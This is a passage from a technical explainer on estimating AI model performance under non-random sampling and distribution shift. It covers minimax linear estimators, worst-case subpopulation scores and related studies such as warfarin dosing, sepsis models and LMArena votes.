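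The evaluator also has to choose the weights. The error is convex in the weights and linear in G, so a minimax theorem allows the order to be swapped, with the adversary committing to G before the evaluator responds. For a given G and a given draw, the best weights solve the linear equations

$$G_{AA}\,k = G_{A}\,b ,$$

where b puts weight $1/|B|$ on each target item, $G_A$ keeps the rows of G for the sampled items, and $G_{AA}$ keeps only their rows and columns. These are the weights that would best predict the target average if the values were random, with mean zero and covariance matrix G. So the program amounts to finding the covariance matrix under which the best linear prediction is least accurate.

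With two items, G has a single unknown entry, ρ. The best weight is $(1+\rho)/2$ and the resulting error is $(1-\rho^2)/4$. The adversary picks ρ = 0 to maximize this error, which again gives a weight of 0.5 and an error of 0.25.

Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting estimator has a worst-case error at most π/2 times that of the best semilinear one. If D is too complicated to write out, the evaluator can run the program on simulated draws, which adds a small error. The largest gap they know of between the best semilinear estimator and the best unrestricted one comes from a computer search over small examples, where the errors were 0.6652 and 0.6627. They conjecture that the ratio of the two errors never exceeds some small constant, but have no proof.

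### Items with unequal chances of selection

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues used 50 items and estimated the average of all 50. Each item entered the sample independently, with probability 0.1 for the first 25 and 0.5 for the others. They compared the program's estimator with inverse weighting and with a method that averages each half separately and then averages the two results. The table gives expected squared errors on the scale from −1 to 1.

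| Item values | Inverse weighting | Separate averages | Semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| 1 in the rarely sampled half, −1 in the other | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Alternating 1 and −1 within each half | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.052 |
| Worst-case bound | 0.101 | 0.122 | 0.053 |

In score units, the worst-case bounds correspond to typical errors of about 0.16, 0.17 and 0.12. Inverse weighting is inaccurate even when every value is 1, because the number of sampled items varies and the weights do not adjust for it. On average, the sample includes only 2.5 items from the rarely sampled half, and each counts five times as much as an item from the other half. The separate averages do adjust, but they depend heavily on those two or three items when the values within a half differ.

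The program's estimator has nearly the same error in every row, as minimax methods often do. When all the values within a half are equal, its error is almost three times that of the separate averages. An evaluator who expects such uniform values would do better with the separate averages, but right-or-wrong scores are rarely that uniform. For example, when a model scores 0.50 on a group of items, it gets half of them right and half wrong, which is the most variation possible.

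### Samples that grow by recruitment

In snowball sampling, each person in a study recruits acquaintances, so who joins depends on who is already in the study. A set of test prompts could grow similarly if its writers kept adding variations on earlier prompts. Chen and colleagues simulated this with 50 random points in a square. The sample started from one point, every sampled point recruited two of its five nearest neighbours, and the target was again the whole population.

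Brown-Cohen (2021), in *Faster Algorithms and Constant Lower Bounds for the Worst-Case Expected Error*, reran this experiment with samples of 25. For values that rose steadily across the square, the expected squared error was 0.082 for the sample average and 0.032 for the program's estimator. The worst-case bounds were 0.690 and 0.135, respectively. A recruited sample can easily miss a whole region of the square. The sample average still gives every sampled point the same weight, while the program's weights can depend on where the sampled points are.

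### Predicting the next stretch of data

The framework also covers cases where the samples come from the past and the targets lie in the future. In *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, Qiao and Valiant (2019) consider a sequence of n numbers between 0 and 1 that an adversary chooses in advance. A forecaster watches the numbers arrive and must predict the average of the next block of numbers, choosing when to predict and how long the block is.

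Suppose $n = 2^k$. In a method from the computer scientist Andrew Drucker, the forecaster picks one of the k window lengths 1, 2, 4, …, $2^{k-1}$ at random, then picks a random block of twice that length. The forecaster watches the first half of the block and predicts that the second half will have the same average. The expected squared error is at most 1/k for every sequence.

The reason is a piece of algebra. If a block with average μ has halves with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, then

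$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 = 4\Bigl[\frac{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2}{2} - \mu^2\Bigr].$$

The left side is the squared error of the prediction. Averaging both sides over all blocks of one length, then summing over all k lengths, cancels everything on the right except four times the variance of the whole sequence, which is at most 1. The errors for the k lengths therefore sum to at most 1, so a length picked at random has an expected error of at most 1/k. Intuitively, a sequence that varies a lot from day to day must vary little over longer periods, and vice versa.

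But 1/k shrinks very slowly as the sequence grows. Always answering 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the guarantee improves on that only when the sequence has more than 16 numbers. With 1,024 days of data, the guarantee still allows a typical error of 0.32, and reducing that to 0.10 would take $2^{100}$ days. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

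The result also depends on the forecaster being free to choose when the forecast starts and how much it covers. If the forecast always starts at the same time, has the same length or covers everything that remains, then some sequence causes a squared error of at least 1/64, however long the history. A company that wants a score for the coming quarter has fixed both the start and the length. Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity*, study forecasters who can start only at certain times. If the gaps between those times keep doubling, the worst-case error never falls below some constant, however many times are permitted.

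The gains in a small experiment are modest. In Brown-Cohen's version, with 32 time steps and a random start and window length, the worst-case bound on the scale from −1 to 1 was 1.208 for repeating the recent average and 0.498 for the program's estimator. Always answering 0, regardless of the data, has a worst-case error of 1 on that scale. The program's estimator halves that error, but its typical error can still be up to 0.35 in score units.

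### From averages to regression

Chen and colleagues extend their method to linear regression, where the evaluator wants the least-squares coefficients β that predict y from d features on the target items. These coefficients depend only on the target-set averages of the products of each pair of features and of each feature with y. The method estimates these averages from the sample and solves for β.

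Suppose that all features and outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and that the method can estimate any single average with a mean squared error of at most η. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the target set's matrix of average feature products. The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\beta - \beta\| \le \frac{3\sqrt{\eta\, d^3/\delta}}{\lambda^2} .$$

This bound can be useless. With η = 0.01, five features and δ = 0.1, the numerator is $3\sqrt{12.5}$, or about 10.6. The eigenvalue λ cannot exceed 1, because no diagonal entry of the matrix does, so the bound is at least 10.6. In the best case, where λ = 1, the features are uncorrelated and the true coefficient vector has a length of at most 1, so setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of at most 1.

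The proof requires the bound to be 0.08 or less. With five features and δ = 0.1, η must then be below about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, which even simple random sampling would reach only with around 1.8 million items. An evaluator who already has the features of every target item, for instance from logs, gets the better bound $\sqrt{\eta d/\delta}/\lambda$. In the example this bound is at least 0.71, so it is still not very informative. The actual error may be far smaller than either bound, but an evaluator can't tell from the theorem whether it is.

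### A faster algorithm

The original program needs at least one constraint for each draw of D it uses, and it needs many more draws than items. Brown-Cohen replaces it with a loop that starts from the sample average. Each round finds a nearly worst matrix G for the current weights, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error against that G. After enough rounds, one set of weights is almost as good as the program's, with the same factor of π/2.

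Each round solves a program with only n constraints. For $n^3$ draws, and with the matrix multiplication methods known in 2021, Brown-Cohen estimates the running time at about $n^{7.61}$ for the original and between $n^{4.37}$ and $n^{6.37}$ for the loop, depending on how small the achievable error is.

A simpler version limits the average of the squared values to 1 instead of limiting each value. The worst values are then a scaled leading eigenvector of H, which a computer can find quickly and without losing the factor of π/2. The guarantee still holds for scores recoded to lie between −1 and 1, since they also satisfy this limit, but it is more cautious than necessary because the adversary may give a few items very large values. In the experiment with 50 items and unequal chances, the simpler version's worst-case bound for individually bounded values was 0.062, against 0.053 for the original.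 In the snowball experiment, the simpler version took about 3 seconds on a laptop and the original took about 130.

### When no estimator can do well

For some collection processes, no estimator can guarantee a small error. Brown-Cohen calls D α-non-expanding if the items can be divided into two groups such that, with probability α, the sample lies entirely in one group and the target entirely in the other. Every estimator then has a worst-case expected squared error of at least α/4, however many items there are.

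A short argument shows why, and gives a slightly stronger result. Let the adversary toss a coin and set every value in one group to 1 or −1 accordingly, then toss another coin for the other group. With probability α, the sample shows the evaluator one coin while the target depends only on the other. The expected squared error of a guess about an unseen coin is at least 1. The average error over the coin tosses is therefore at least α, and some result of the tosses must be at least that bad. (Brown-Cohen's own proof works with the median of the estimates, which is where the factor of 4 comes from.)

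When α is 1, the evaluator can do no better in the worst case than to ignore the data and report a score of 0.5. This happens, for example, when a benchmark has no photographs and the evaluator wants a score for requests that include one, because every graded item is in one group and every target item is in the other.

If photograph requests are only a tenth of the target, the condition no longer applies, because the target includes items of both kinds. The same coin toss still gives a lower bound. The unseen tenth moves the target average up or down by 0.1, or 0.05 in score units. This is half the width of the interval that missing overlap caused in the photograph example.

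The condition can hold even when every item is equally likely to be graded. Suppose a company has two customers with equally many requests. It tosses a coin to choose one for a pilot, grades a random sample of that customer's requests, and wants a score for the other customer. Every request had the same chance of being graded, so inverse weighting makes no correction. Yet α is 1, and the pilot guarantees nothing about the other customer unless the evaluator assumes that the two are alike in some way. The guarantee depends on how D draws the sample and the target together, which the selection probabilities of single items do not determine.

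A fixed launch date has the same effect, since the graded items all come before it and the target requests all come after.

### When an evaluator knows the process

An evaluator who picks the items with a random number generator knows D exactly. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that this is easy for a benchmark, where the evaluator decides which tasks to run. Some evaluators instead use a statistical model, fitted to the results of other AI systems, to choose a small subset of the tasks. Kawano and colleagues cite research finding that no such method consistently beats a random subset when the system under test is more accurate than the systems used to fit the model.

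A random subset of a benchmark, though, can only be used to estimate the score on the full benchmark. Nobody drew the benchmark's questions at random from deployment requests, so no known D connects the benchmark to deployment. Pinterest samples its own traffic instead, using a daily random sample to estimate how common policy-violating content is (Kawano et al.).

Often, however, a request reaches a human grader because someone complained or a filter flagged it. The evaluator then doesn't know D. More seriously, when people complain about bad items, an item's value affects its chance of being graded, which the framework doesn't allow. The adversary may give the worst values to the items least likely to be graded, but cannot change those probabilities.

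Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the satisfaction ratings that PRISM participants gave to chatbot responses. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the sample had been random. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals covered the true average much less than 95% of the time. When they sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was sampled was only 0.029. Prediction-powered inference does not solve the problem, because its human grades come from the same skewed sample.

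Knowing D can make an estimate much more accurate. Suppose an evaluator has grades for 1,000 of 10,000 logged requests, and 900 of them are successes. The other 9,000 could all be failures or all be successes, so the true score is between 0.09 and 0.99. An evaluator who doesn't know how the 1,000 were chosen can only report the midpoint, 0.54, which may be off by 0.45. If the evaluator knows they are a simple random sample, the typical error is at most 0.015.

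Strictly speaking, every score in that range is still possible after the random draw. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, make this point about randomized experiments and derive an interval from it. For each possible gap between the averages of the observed and unobserved items, they calculate the probability that the random draw produces a gap no larger than that, and take the lowest such probability over all values within the bounds. They then find the smallest gap for which this lowest probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and report every answer consistent with a gap no larger than that. The interval is valid for a population of any size, without the usual large-sample approximations. They also warn that much of the work on finite populations assumes a known random process, which many observational studies do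 not have.

An evaluator with partial knowledge of the collection process may believe that selection was random for most of the data. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) discusses models in which a limited share of the data departs from random selection in an arbitrary way. If that share may also come from an entirely different population, the minimax error becomes infinite once the share reaches half of the data. Under a more restrictive model, the error can shrink to zero as the sample grows, even when the share approaches one. However, these models assume that the values follow a probability distribution, an assumption Chen and colleagues set out to avoid.

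When D is unknown, the paper suggests writing down several plausible processes and calculating an estimator's worst-case error under each. For a sample of flagged conversations, the candidates might differ in how strongly each type of customer tends to complain. This shows how much the guarantee depends on the choice of D, provided one of the candidates is close to the true process.

Estimates from snowball samples of real people can suffer when the assumed process is wrong. *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs* examined recruitment chains in seven rural regions of the United States, which did not always meet the assumptions behind the standard estimators. These violations affected the estimators' performance, although the results varied less between the studies than one might have feared. The paper suggests presenting estimates under several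 weighting schemes to show how much they depend on the assumed recruitment process.

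## Computing the lowest score over a set of deployment distributions

An evaluator who does not know how the benchmark items relate to deployment requests can instead state how far the two distributions may differ, and calculate the lowest score within that limit. With m(x) fixed and the adversary choosing Q from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the worst-case score is

$$\inf_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[m(X)] .$$

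The guarantee holds only if the real deployment distribution Q is in the set, so the evaluator needs to know what kind of change each set permits.

### Subpopulations of a minimum size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let Q be any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the benchmark distribution P. Formally, $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ for some distribution Q' and some $a \ge \alpha$. This is the same as capping the density ratio of Q to P at 1/α, so with α = 0.5 no kind of input can be more than twice as common in Q as in P.

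To lower the score as far as possible, the adversary gives the maximum weight 1/α to the lowest-scoring inputs until the weights use up all the probability. The worst-case score is therefore the average of m(x) over the lowest-scoring share α of the benchmark. It can also be written as

$$W_\alpha = \sup_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(\eta - m(X))_+\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $(t)_+$ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is the score that cuts off the lowest share α. In finance, analysts use the same tail average to measure the risk of a portfolio, under the name conditional value-at-risk.

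In the running example, the lowest-scoring half of the benchmark consists of all the hard items (20% of the total) and some of the routine ones (30%):

$$W_{0.5} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.90}{0.5} = 0.74 .$$

The true deployment score was 0.70, which is below the computed worst case. The calculation was correct, but the set allowed hard items to become at most twice as common, and in deployment they became 2.5 times as common. With a cap of 2.5 (α = 0.4), the worst-case score is 0.70.

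Because the cap limits relative change, the same cap allows different shares of hard inputs on different benchmarks. If a benchmark has 990 routine items and 10 hard ones, a cap of 2.5 allows hard inputs to make up at most 2.5% of deployment, and the worst-case score is 0.89. To include a deployment where half of the inputs are hard, the evaluator would need a cap of 50.

A company can sometimes say what score is acceptable more easily than how much the mix could change. In that case, Li and colleagues look for the smallest α at which the worst case is still acceptable. If the company needs a score of 0.60, the smallest α is about 0.27, so every subpopulation that makes up at least 27% of the benchmark scores at least 0.60.

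### Limiting the average change

A chi-square ball limits the average squared change in frequency instead of the largest change:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(w(X) - 1)^2\bigr] \le \rho .$$

The worst-case score follows in one line from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The weights average one under P, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[m] - \theta_P = \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(w-1)(m-\theta_P)\bigr] \ge -\sqrt{\rho\,\operatorname{Var}_P(m(X))} .$$

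The adversary reaches this bound with weights that decrease linearly in the score,

$$w(x) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\operatorname{Var}_P(m(X))}}\;\bigl(m(x) - \theta_P\bigr),$$

as long as none of them is negative. For a larger ρ, some weights would have to be negative, and the true worst case is then less severe than the formula.

The deployment in the running example has a chi-squared divergence of $0.8 \times 0.375^2 + 0.2 \times 1.5^2 = 0.5625$ from the benchmark, so it lies on the edge of a ball with that radius. The standard deviation of m(x) over the benchmark is 0.16, and the worst-case score is $0.82 - 0.75 \times 0.16 = 0.70$. The adversary's weights, 0.625 and 2.5, equal the real density ratios because, with only two types of item, the only way to lower the score is to shift weight to the lower-scoring type.

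The two sets differ more in how they treat rare inputs. In a chi-square ball, an input type with benchmark share p can grow to at most $p + \sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$. At ρ = 0.5625, a type that makes up 1% of the benchmark can grow to 8.5% of deployment, while a cap of 2.5 would limit it to 2.5%. The chi-square ball therefore suits an evaluator who worries that a rare input type could become fairly common.

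### Allowing inputs that the benchmark lacks

Reweighting can never introduce a kind of input that the benchmark distribution cannot produce. A Wasserstein ball can, because it limits how far probability has to move. It contains every Q whose optimal transport distance from P is at most r, for some measure d(x, z) of how different two inputs are. Under mild conditions, the worst-case score is

$$\sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\inf_z \bigl(m(z) + \lambda\, d(X,z)\bigr)\Bigr] - \lambda r\Bigr\} .$$

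λ is the penalty per unit of distance. The adversary moves a benchmark input only if the move lowers the input's score by more than λ times the distance moved.

If every input is either routine or hard, and the two types are one unit apart, moving a share r of the inputs from routine to hard lowers the score by 0.40r. With a radius of 0.3, the lowest score is 0.70. In this special case, the transport distance is the share of inputs that changes type, which statisticians call the total variation distance.

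If deployment can also contain inputs harder than any in the benchmark, and the score changes by at most C per unit of distance, the worst case is no lower than $\theta_P - Cr$. The term $Cr$ is the same product of a smoothness limit and a transport distance that gave the worst-case bias for minimax linear estimators. Without such a limit, the score can fall a lot even when the radius is small. For example, if a length limit in the model's software makes the score zero at a distance of 0.1 beyond the hard items, the adversary can move all the hard items there with a radius of only 0.02, and the score falls from 0.82 to 0.72. An evaluator can't calculate the worst case from benchmark results, because the formula uses m(z) at inputs that nobody has graded.

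### Reweighting types or individual answers

So far the adversary could change only the mix of routine and hard inputs. Suppose it can also reweight individual answers, giving the model's wrong answers more weight than its right ones. Wrong answers are 18% of the benchmark results. With a cap of 2, they can reach 36%, so the lowest possible score falls from 0.74 to 0.64.

For the chi-square ball, the variance is now that of the right-or-wrong scores, $0.82 \times 0.18 = 0.1476$, so the worst-case score is $0.82 - 0.75\sqrt{0.1476} = 0.53$.

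| Limit on the shift | Only the mix of types changes | Individual answers reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2 times as common | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| No more than 2.5 times as common | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Chi-square radius 0.5625 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The total variance of the scores splits into a part between types and a part within them:

$$0.1476 = \underbrace{0.0256}_{\text{between types}} + \underbrace{0.1220}_{\text{within types}} .$$

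An adversary limited to types can use only the first part of the variance. Every further attribute the evaluator records, such as length or topic, may move some variance from the second part to the first and lower the worst-case score. The chi-square formula multiplies the radius by the variance, so going from types to individual answers has the same effect as keeping the types and making the radius 5.8 times as large. An evaluator who reports a radius without the list of attributes has not fully stated the assumption.

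The first column allows only covariate shift, while the second also allows conditional shift. In one of the distributions that gives 0.64, the model scores 0.78 on routine inputs and 0.28 on hard ones. That distribution could arise if attackers kept resending the prompts on which the model fails, but it may be far too pessimistic for ordinary customers, who don't know in advance which requests will fail.

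But the bounds in the first column can be too high. When accuracy on hard requests fell to 0.30 in the earlier example, the true score was 0.60, below the bound of 0.70, even though the mix of types stayed within the limit. Recording more attributes protects against such hidden changes but lowers the guaranteed score.

### Estimating the worst case from right and wrong answers

The calculations above assumed that m(x) was known. In practice, the evaluator sees one right or wrong answer per item. Sorting these raw answers and averaging the lowest half would give 0.64, no matter how few attributes the evaluator meant to use. To get 0.74, the evaluator has to estimate the expected score for each combination of attributes.

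Li and colleagues do this in two stages. They fit a regression $\hat m$ of the outcome on the chosen attributes using one part of the data, then compute the tail average of its predictions on the rest. The simple version of this estimate inherits the regression's errors. If the fitted scores were 0.88 for routine items and 0.56 for hard ones, the estimate at α = 0.4 would be 0.72 instead of 0.70. So they add a correction based on the actual outcomes. Written for scores instead of losses, their estimator is

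$$\hat W_\alpha = \sup_\eta\Bigl\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i}(\eta - \hat m(x_i))_+\Bigr\} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat\tau(x_i)\bigl(s_i - \hat m(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $\hat\tau(x)$ is 1/α for items whose predicted score is in the lowest share α, and 0 for the others. The correction has the same form as in the doubly robust estimator, with the adversary's weights in place of the density ratio. In the example, it is −0.02 and restores the estimate to 0.70. (With only two types, the routine items are at the cutoff and get a partial weight of 0.625.) Cross-fitting lets the method use every item.

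When the selected items make up exactly a share α of the sample, the predictions cancel, and the estimate is the average real score of those items. The regression is then needed only to choose the items. Any group of that size scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one, so a regression that chooses the wrong items overestimates the worst-case score on average. A regression that ranked items at random would give an estimate of about 0.82 for every α.

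Li and colleagues prove that an ordinary confidence interval is valid in large samples if the regression's largest error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$, the predicted scores don't cluster at the cutoff, and some other conditions hold. The estimate still becomes less precise as α gets smaller. The worst 5% of 1,000 items is only 50 items, and the average of 50 right-or-wrong scores can have a standard error of 0.07.

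They applied the method to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between people. They compared four models that predict the dose, and let the subpopulations depend on all the recorded features. A plain linear regression did about as well as the more complex models, even in the worst 5% of patients. But every model did much worse on those patients than on average, with squared errors up to six times as large.

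In their other application, Li and colleagues tested whether a worst-case score helps to choose a model for future data. Four models that sort satellite images into 62 categories of land use were about equally accurate on 11,483 images taken up to 2013. Li and colleagues estimated each model's worst-case loss on those images, with subpopulations defined by details such as place, year and cloud cover, and then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

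| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| DenseNet ERM | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet IRM | 0.59 | 2.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

DenseNet IRM had the best average loss on the older images, but CLIP WiSE-FT had a much better worst-case loss, and the gap widened as the subpopulations got smaller. CLIP WiSE-FT then did best on the later images, both overall and in Africa. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one dataset and four models, only one of which stood out. The worst-case loss was useful here for ranking the models, but it guaranteed nothing about 2016 to 2018, since no subpopulation of the older images contains pictures from those years.

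### Letting only one part of the distribution change

An adversary who can reweight every attribute at once may produce a population that nobody expects. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) let the evaluator choose which variables keep a fixed distribution and which may change in their conditional distribution given the fixed ones. The adversary then selects the same share of data at every value of the fixed variables.

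Suppose the company is confident that 20% of its requests will be hard but unsure how many of those will refer to a policy document. In the benchmark, half of the hard items refer to one, and the model scores 0.30 on those and 0.70 on the other hard items. The adversary can't add hard requests, but a cap of 2 lets it make every hard request refer to a document, so the worst-case score is $0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.78$. If the share of hard requests could change too, the worst-case score would be 0.74.

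The single cutoff η in the formula becomes a function of the fixed variables, and the analyst estimates this function by quantile regression. The estimator corrects for the regression's errors as Li and colleagues' estimator does. If the attributes that may change are all discrete, many predicted scores can equal the cutoff, so the method adds a little random noise to break the ties. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a regression that smooths over small groups with high losses can make the worst case look milder than it is.

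One study tested the method on models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The records covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, and the evaluation used 10,000 patients held out from training. It kept patients' demographics and disease status fixed and allowed doctors' decisions about ordering a laboratory test to change. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at this hospital and 23% at another with similar patients. In the worst-case calculation, the ordering rate reached 23% when the selected share was 0.39. The predicted accuracy at that share was roughly equal to the model's real accuracy at the second hospital, well within the 95% interval.

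The check is less demanding than it sounds. Subbaswamy and colleagues used the second hospital's test-ordering rate to choose which share to look at, so they did not have to guess the size of the shift. The theory also doesn't predict an exact match, because a worst-case score is a lower limit and a real hospital has no reason to order tests in the most damaging way. Accuracy is a crude measure here too, since only 2.1% of patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right almost 98% of the time.

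Li and colleagues argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues treat the cutoff as a separately estimated quantity without properly correcting for errors in it, and that the proof contains mistakes. They may be right about the proof, but the estimator seems less vulnerable to their criticism. The cutoff is the value that optimizes the tail-average formula, so a small error in it changes the result only in proportion to the error squared. The correction term doesn't add a larger error, because its expected value at the true m(x) is zero whatever the cutoff.

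### How much scores vary within a benchmark

A worst-case score matters only if the model does better on some parts of the benchmark than on others. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied these differences using 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2). For each model, they grouped questions with similar predicted probabilities into 2 to 20 subdomains. They then calculated a measure called HARMONY.

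Let subdomain i contain a share $v_i$ of the questions, let the model's accuracy on it be $a_i$, and let μ be the overall accuracy. Each subdomain gets a mass

$$p_i \propto v_i \exp\Bigl(-\Bigl(\frac{a_i - \mu}{b}\Bigr)^2\Bigr),$$

and the masses are scaled to add up to one. HARMONY is their entropy divided by its largest possible value, log k for k subdomains. It ranges from 0, when a single subdomain has all the mass, to 1, when they share it equally. The bandwidth b is 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their own median, but at least 0.02. For the running example, b is 0.30 and HARMONY is 0.39.

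HARMONY varied widely between benchmarks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed questions that were very similar to others, so that no subdomain dominated. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), but often changed by a statistically significant amount on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical test PubMedQA. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers removed up to half of the questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY and as little as 5% from the others.

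HARMONY seems to depend less on how the questions are grouped than one might expect. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the model-specific subdomains with fixed ones, based on a separate model's text embeddings, the new HARMONY values had a correlation of 0.90 with the old ones. A model with a higher average score can also have a lower HARMONY. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the larger of two Qwen3 models scored 80.1 and the smaller scored 76.3, but the larger model's HARMONY was slightly lower.

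A benchmark with high HARMONY can still have a worst-case score far below its average. If a benchmark were half routine and half hard, with scores of 0.90 and 0.50, both types would be equally far from the mean of 0.70 and HARMONY would be exactly 1. Yet the score could fall to 0.50 if hard inputs became twice as common. Because the bandwidth grows with the spread of the accuracies, making every difference ten times as large can also leave HARMONY unchanged. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that HARMONY describes how performance is distributed, not how much it varies. To find out how far the score could fall, an evaluator needs the subdomain accuracies themselves.

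### Votes in different languages

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between groups of users on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. They grouped 37,109 votes on 23 models, cast from April to July 2025, by the language of the prompt. About 71% involved English prompts, and the rest involved Polish, Russian or Chinese ones.

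They replace the ranking of models with a lottery, which gives each model a probability of being picked. Under the overall mix of votes, an ordinary maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against any single opponent. Their robust version maximizes the lowest win rate over all opponents and over an uncertainty set of language mixes. This set contains every mix within a given total variation distance of the observed one. The distance can range from zero, which allows only the observed mix, to a value large enough to allow any mix of the four languages. The worst-case win rate can't exceed 50%, because the opponent could be the same lottery.

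With the observed mix, the lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. When any mix was possible, Khalaf and colleagues found that the best lottery picked Gemini 2.5 Pro 36% of the time, DeepSeek R1 30%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27% and Claude Opus 4 7%. On held-out votes, allowing larger changes in the mix raised the win rate for the worst-served languages and lowered it slightly for the best-served ones. They saw a similar trade-off in another set of votes, grouped by the voters' ethnicity. These models are well over a year old, so the result is useful as evidence that preferences differ between groups, not as advice on which model to use.

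Khalaf and colleagues also report how often two languages disagree about which of two models is better. For the five most disputed pairs, the rate was between 42% and 47%. These figures are less solid than they look. In the most disputed pair, English prompts favoured Opus 4, while the other three languages favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash. But that pair had only 86 comparisons, of which 54 were in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. The rate is the chance that two randomly drawn comparisons come from languages on opposite sides:

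$$2 \times \frac{54}{86} \times \frac{32}{86} = 0.467 .$$

It depends on which model is ahead in each language but not on how far ahead, and it can't exceed 50%. If two models were equally popular, one would lead in English and the other in the remaining three languages about one time in eight by chance. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so we should expect some splits like this among the most disputed pairs. The results on held-out votes are better evidence because they draw on many more comparisons.

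### Can a worst-case score rank models fairly?

Suppose the company is choosing between two models. Model A is the one in the running example. Model B scores 0.80 on both routine and hard requests. Half of the requests of each type are long, and B scores 0.60 on long requests and 1.00 on short ones. Length does not affect A's scores. The table shows the worst-case scores when no recorded kind of request can become more than 2.5 times as common.

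| Attributes recorded | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (benchmark average) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Difficulty | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Length | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Difficulty and length | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Individual answers reweighted | 0.55 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who recorded only difficulty would choose B, and one who recorded only length would choose A, although the models are the same in both rows. A developer who can influence which attributes an evaluator records can therefore influence the ranking. Even a careful evaluator will favour models whose weaknesses involve unrecorded attributes.

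Letting the adversary reweight individual answers avoids having to choose attributes, but it doesn't help rank models. For right-or-wrong scores, the worst-case score is then $1 - (1 - \theta_P)/\alpha$, or zero if that is negative. This depends only on the benchmark average, so it never ranks a model above one with a higher average.

The estimate can also favour one model over another. When a model's failures are hard to predict from the attributes, the regression misses its weak spots and the estimated worst-case score is too high. Using the same attributes and the same type of regression for every model makes the comparison fairer but does not remove this problem.

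*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction models, points out that the best achievable performance can differ between groups of patients, which complicates any definition of the worst case. In a benchmark, if the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the items in some group, a model that answers every item correctly will score 0.90 there, so a low score for that group partly reflects errors in the answer key. An evaluator could use regret, the gap between a model's score and the best achievable score in each group, but would first have to estimate the best achievable score.

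Another problem is that the two worst cases belong to different deployments. With both attributes recorded, A's 0.70 occurs when half the requests are hard, and B's 0.60 occurs when all of them are long. The company will have only one mix of requests, so it would learn more from the range of the difference between the models' scores over the same set of mixes. A can be ahead by up to 0.30 if the mix shifts toward long routine requests, and behind by up to 0.20 if it shifts toward short requests, especially hard ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they scored their sepsis model and qSOFA, a simple warning score already used in hospitals, on the same worst-case patients. The sepsis model was significantly more accurate at every size of shift they tried, even though they had selected the patients to make it perform as badly as possible.

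## Fitting a regression that predicts scores under shift

A company may need a predicted score for each request, for instance so that it can send the requests its model will probably fail to a person. The regression $\hat m(x)$ that an evaluator averages to estimate the deployment score can also supply these predictions. The usual measure of its error is the mean squared distance from the true expected scores over deployment,

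$$\mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[(\hat m(X) - m(X))^2\bigr].$$

The average prediction differs from $\theta_Q$ by at most the square root of this quantity, so a guarantee for the regression also covers the deployment score. A guarantee for the deployment score doesn't cover the regression. In the running example, predicting 0.70 for every request gives the right average but is off by 0.20 on each request.

### Linear regression when the inputs change

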